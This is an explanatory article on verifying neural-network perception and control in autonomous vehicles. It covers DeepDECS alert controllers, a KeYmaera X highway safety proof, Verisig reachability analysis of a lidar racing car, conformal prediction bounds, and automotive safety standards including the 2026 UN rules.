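| Label "inattentive" or check failed | 95% | 55 | 99 |

None of these policies beats another on both risk and false alerts, so all three are Pareto-optimal within this list. If the risk limit were 60, only the last would qualify. Without the check, the controller could only use the middle policy, always give alerts, or never give them.

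The real controller can choose any of eight combinations of alerts for each label and check result. With one check and three labels, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible controllers. A second check makes the number far larger, so Calinescu and his co-authors used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

### Calibrated confidence

The first check in DeepDECS passes an input if the network's highest softmax probability is at least 0.8. These probabilities are often too high. For example, a network may give its labels a probability of 95% when only 80% of them are right. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right.

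Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate a network. It divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + exp(s₃/T))

Engineers choose T so that the probabilities fit the true labels of data not used for training. Suppose the three scores are 4, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the highest probability is 0.94 and the input passes the check. With T = 2, that probability falls to 0.74 and the input fails. The predicted label stays the same because the scores keep their order.

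A single value of T corrects the average overconfidence on the calibration data. It doesn't help much with a new kind of driver, for whom the network may be confidently wrong.

### A robustness check that is fast enough

The second check tests whether the label stays the same within an L2 ball of radius 0.05 around the input. DeepDECS doesn't use Marabou for this, because the radius searches described earlier took minutes, and even a single query might not finish before the next check, 4 seconds later.

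DeepDECS instead uses GloRo Net, a method that adds an extra output to the network. The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. If the gap between the two highest scores can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, moving the input by 0.05 can change the gap by at most 0.5. A lead of 0.6 therefore proves that the label can't change. The check takes hardly longer than running the network, but some robust inputs fail it because the limit has to cover the steepest change anywhere.

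Before DeepDECS, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher planned to use regions verified in advance (*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, 2021). Much like the run-time lookup described earlier, their controller would have assumed a lower level of attention whenever the sensor data fell outside those regions. They considered the network accurate enough because the cars they had in mind could always stop themselves if the driver didn't respond. Better alerts would mainly reduce how often a car had to stop in a motorway lane.

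### What the checks achieved

The share of drivers whom the network labelled correctly depended strongly on the checks:

| Test inputs | Attentive | Semi-attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 49% | 65% |
| Passed both checks | 88% | 72% | 90% |
| Failed both checks | 35% | 37% | 61% |

Over the whole test set, the network mislabelled about 20% of inattentive drivers as "attentive", which is the most dangerous mistake. Even among inputs that passed both checks, it mislabelled 10% of inattentive drivers.

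For a 45-minute trip, the team limited the expected risk to 100 and the expected nuisance to 6,000. Each check adds 1 to the risk if the driver is semi-attentive and 4 if the driver is inattentive, so a driver could be inattentive for a total of 100 seconds before reaching the limit. Giving all three alerts to an attentive driver adds 20 to the nuisance. The nuisance limit would allow 20 minutes of constant false alerts, although the search also minimizes nuisance. The team chose these scores, so a risk of 100 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of a crash.

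Calinescu and colleagues compared their best controllers with those that would be possible if the network never made a mistake. The average distance between the two sets was:

| Checks used | Distance from perfect perception |
|---|---|
| None | 300.2 |
| Robustness only | 77.9 |
| Confidence only | 48.4 |
| Both | 40.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the confidence check, which involves no proof. Adding the robustness check helps only a little. The distances probably reflect nuisance more than risk, since nuisance is in the thousands.

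### What the DeepDECS guarantee depends on

DeepDECS guarantees that the expected risk, as calculated from the Markov chain, stays within the limit. The chain's probabilities are right only if the test data represent the drivers and situations the car will meet, and even then they are exact only in the limit of an infinitely large test set. The test inputs were 25% of the data from the DeepTake simulator study, which had 17 usable participants. The network could have a much higher error rate for a driver who wears different glasses or behaves differently.

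More checks require more data, because each one divides the test set further. Calinescu and his co-authors prove that an additional check can't make the best controller worse, since the controller can ignore it, but their proof assumes that the probabilities are exact. If a group contains only five inattentive drivers, its estimated error rate is very unreliable.

The chain also treats the network's mistakes as independent from one check to the next. In practice, if the network misreads a driver once, it will probably misread them again 4 seconds later. In the worked example, the middle policy misses 17.5% of inattentive drivers at each check. If those misses are independent, an average lapse in attention lasts 2.4 checks. If the network instead misses the same drivers throughout their lapses, the average is 5.2 checks and the expected risk rises from 63 to 132. A controller that met a limit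 of 100 in the model would then exceed it on the road.

The team could test for this by comparing the chain's predictions with label sequences recorded during complete drives. They tested their other example, a controller that helps a mobile robot avoid collisions, in simulated journeys, and the predictions became more accurate as the journeys got longer. They report no such test of the alert controller with drivers.

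### A highway proof for trips of any length

Engineers can prove things about a car's motion that they can't prove about a driver's attention, because the motion follows known equations. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) study a car that follows another along a straight highway lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems in which software makes decisions at certain moments and the vehicle moves continuously in between.

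The main condition is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. Let v be the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car ahead. Let b be the braking that the car behind can rely on, B the hardest braking possible for the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The distance between the two cars' positions must then satisfy

distance > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with b = 5, B = 8 and L = 5. The car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 56.25. The distance must be more than the difference plus L, which is 38.75 metres.

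The controller may do something other than brake only if the condition will still hold at its next decision. If that decision could come 1 second later, keeping a constant speed uses another 30 metres, so the car needs 68.75 metres. It needs 103.75 metres to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared.

The condition is an invariant, which means that if it is true at the start, every permitted action keeps it true. By proving this once, Prebet and his co-authors rule out a collision for a trip of any length. They also proved the corresponding result for a car with another vehicle behind it.

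The proof rests on few assumptions about how the other car drives. That car may brake or accelerate at any moment, within known limits on its speed and acceleration, but may not reverse. The controlled car must react at least once every T seconds and always be able to brake at a known minimum rate. The model has no sensing errors, so the controller has both cars' exact positions and speeds. It also has only one lane, so the proof doesn't cover a car that cuts in and suddenly halves the distance to the car ahead.

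Small sensing errors would be easy to allow for. If a radar can overestimate the distance to the car ahead by up to 2 metres, the controller can subtract 2 metres from every reading. It is much harder to allow for a radar that misses the car.

### Checking a trained network against the highway rule

The highway proof establishes which actions are safe, but not whether a particular network chooses them. KeYmaera X can turn the safe controller into a formula that compares the network's inputs with its chosen action. Engineers can use this formula while the car is driving, either to replace an unsafe action with braking or to select the network's most probable safe action. They can also try to prove in advance that the network always satisfies the formula. Marabou can't express this query exactly because the formula contains squared speeds, so the team used NCubeV, a verifier that accepts polynomials.

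NCubeV checked a network trained in highway-env, a popular driving simulator, to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network could choose an unsafe action. Starting the simulator from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. The simulator produced 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

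Hard braking by other cars was rare in the network's training. In a separate test of 1,000 drives that began in safe positions, the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had weaker brakes. The network's car crashed in 99.6% of these drives. With either of the run-time methods, it never crashed.

The team then trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops. It completed 1,000 such drives without a crash, this time with full braking power. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and the simulator confirmed thousands of crashes from them, so someone relying on ordinary testing alone would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. These counts don't give the probability of a crash, because some of the starting positions may be very rare in traffic.

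Prebet and colleagues also found faults in the simulator. By default, the "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 10 and the target is 20, "braking" sets the target to 15 and the car accelerates. The written specification describes a real brake, so the team changed the setting before training their networks. In a few other cases, the simulated car crashed even though it was braking as the proof required. Most of these crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps and disappeared with finer ones.

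### The racing car that met a shiny wall

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared proofs with the behaviour of a physical one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives along a hallway and around a right-angled corner. Its network receives lidar distances and chooses a steering angle ten times a second, while the throttle stays constant.

The team used the tool Verisig to calculate a reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could have at each moment. Verisig starts with all the possible starting positions, works out every lidar reading the car could receive there, then every steering angle the network could output, and then every place the car could go. It repeats this for 70 decisions, which cover 7 seconds of driving. If no position in the set is within 30 centimetres of a wall, the model car is safe for those 7 seconds.

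The sets grow because each step adds some approximation error. To limit this, the team divided the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into slices of 0.5 centimetres or less. Each slice took 1.1 to 6.4 hours on average, depending on the network. About a tenth of that time was spent on the network, and most of it was spent on the car's motion and on working out which wall each laser beam would hit.

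The real lidar has 1,081 beams, but Verisig verified no network that used 61. It verified ten of the 12 networks that used 21 beams and, except for two slices that didn't finish, one network that used 41.

The team then drove the physical car ten times with each of the 12 networks, in a hallway of the same size as the one in the model. Their results for the ten verified networks add up as follows:

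| Hallway | Safe runs, verified networks |
|---|---|
| Most shiny surfaces covered | 90 of 100 |
| Unmodified | 64 of 100 |

Shiny surfaces can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, which makes a wall look like open space. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one that Verisig had failed to verify was safe in eight. The proofs were correct for the model, but the model did not include the reflections, which caused most of the crashes.

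The rest of the lidar model was fairly accurate. More than 90% of the beams that weren't reflected away were within 5 centimetres of its predictions. Ivanov and colleagues also reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the corner. But they couldn't train a network that coped with the missing beams, so they had no better network to verify.

### Statistical limits on perception error

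One way to deal with such faults is to measure the perception errors instead of modelling their causes. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated version of the same racing car. A network and a filter estimate the car's position relative to its ideal path, and a simple rule steers the car from this estimate.

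Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a limit for the next run. Record the largest error in each of N calibration runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a confidence of 1 − α, the limit is the error in position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a confidence of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next run's error has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound, however the errors are distributed, provided that the runs are exchangeable, so that the new run is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest error.

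A single limit for the whole track would be too loose on the straights, because most of the large errors occur near the corner. The team therefore divides the track into areas with separate limits. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, it splits the permitted 5% failure rate among the areas. If it splits the rate equally among nine areas and 1,000 calibration runs cross each one, each area's limit is the fifth-largest error recorded there. Verisig then calculates the reachable set, allowing any error up to the area's limit at each step.

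With nine areas, the car stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls throughout the 5-second run. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within their limits 97.5% of the time, above the required 95%. The calculation took 212.5 hours. An earlier method, which sets a limit for each moment instead of each area, gave a minimum distance of 19.99 centimetres in 198 hours, so the gain was about a centimetre.

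The program spent much of its time on cases where the car might steer either left or right, because it has to follow each choice separately. It merges similar cases once there are more than 300. Lowering that limit to 100 gave the same distance from the wall in 109.4 hours, but lowering it to 25 reduced the distance to 8.99 centimetres.

A confidence of 95% for 5 seconds is far too low for a car on the road. An hour of driving has 720 such periods, and the errors could exceed their limits in 36 of them. That wouldn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof wouldn't cover those periods. Reducing the permitted rate to one in a million with conformal prediction would take at least 999,999 calibration runs.

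The calibration runs must also resemble future driving. Limits measured in a hallway with its shiny surfaces covered wouldn't hold once somebody removed the covers. Changing the steering rule would also require new runs, because the car would visit different positions and make different perception errors.

### The safety case and the standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the takeover predictor, the main claim might be that drivers get enough time to take over. A proof that the prediction never changes from "slow" to "fast" within certain input regions could support part of that claim. The developer would also need evidence that the labels are right, that real drivers fall inside those regions often enough, and that the car responds safely when drivers fall outside them.

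Four documents shape such arguments for road vehicles, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Document | Subject | Example for the takeover predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electronics and software | A memory error changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | The network works as designed but labels a slow driver "fast" |
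| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in vehicles | All the obstacles in the training data are on the right |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | The argument never considers drivers unlike those in the study |

Under ISO 26262, manufacturers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous development. For levels C and D, the 2018 edition recommends formal verification as one of several ways to check software units. This recommendation was written for conventional code, so it suits DeepDECS's controller or the highway monitor better than a table of trained weights.

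ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual driver, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A counterexample from Marabou could reveal such a condition if it matches a situation that can happen on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this work to AI components, including the selection of their data. UL 4600 lets the developer choose the methods but requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it.

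None of the four requires a formal proof about a neural network. A developer can still offer one as evidence, and the assessor must decide how much it adds. The ISO/IEC standard on neural network robustness mentioned earlier explains how to use formal methods on networks, but it isn't specific to vehicles.

### The UN rules of 2026

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation. The Straits Times says they take effect in January 2027, whereas ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* says about a month after adoption. The two dates may refer to different regulations.

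Under global rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must present structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also monitor vehicles in service and record driving data. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have endorsed the rules.

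GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a database of vehicle rules, summarises the technical regulation. The summary lists virtual tests, track tests, tests on real roads and a safety case, but doesn't mention formal verification. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore include a proof in its safety case, but neither source suggests that a proof would replace any of the testing.

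UN News (2026) reports that virtual tests must meet strict credibility criteria. The highway study shows why this matters, since a simulator in which "brake" can mean "accelerate" is a poor basis for a test or a proof. The FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as the start of a framework that will need further refinement, not as final validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

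### Use in industry

The studies of Audi and Airbus networks described earlier show that companies are interested in the methods and have networks small enough to analyse, at least in part. They don't show that any manufacturer has relied on such a proof when deciding to sell a vehicle.

Proofs about driving rules are closer to industrial practice than proofs about networks. In 2017 Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their formula for a safe following distance resembles the one in the highway proof, with an allowance for reaction time and hard braking by the car ahead. A car can apply such a rule to the output of any planner, however large its network, but the rule still depends on the car's sensors detecting the vehicle in front.
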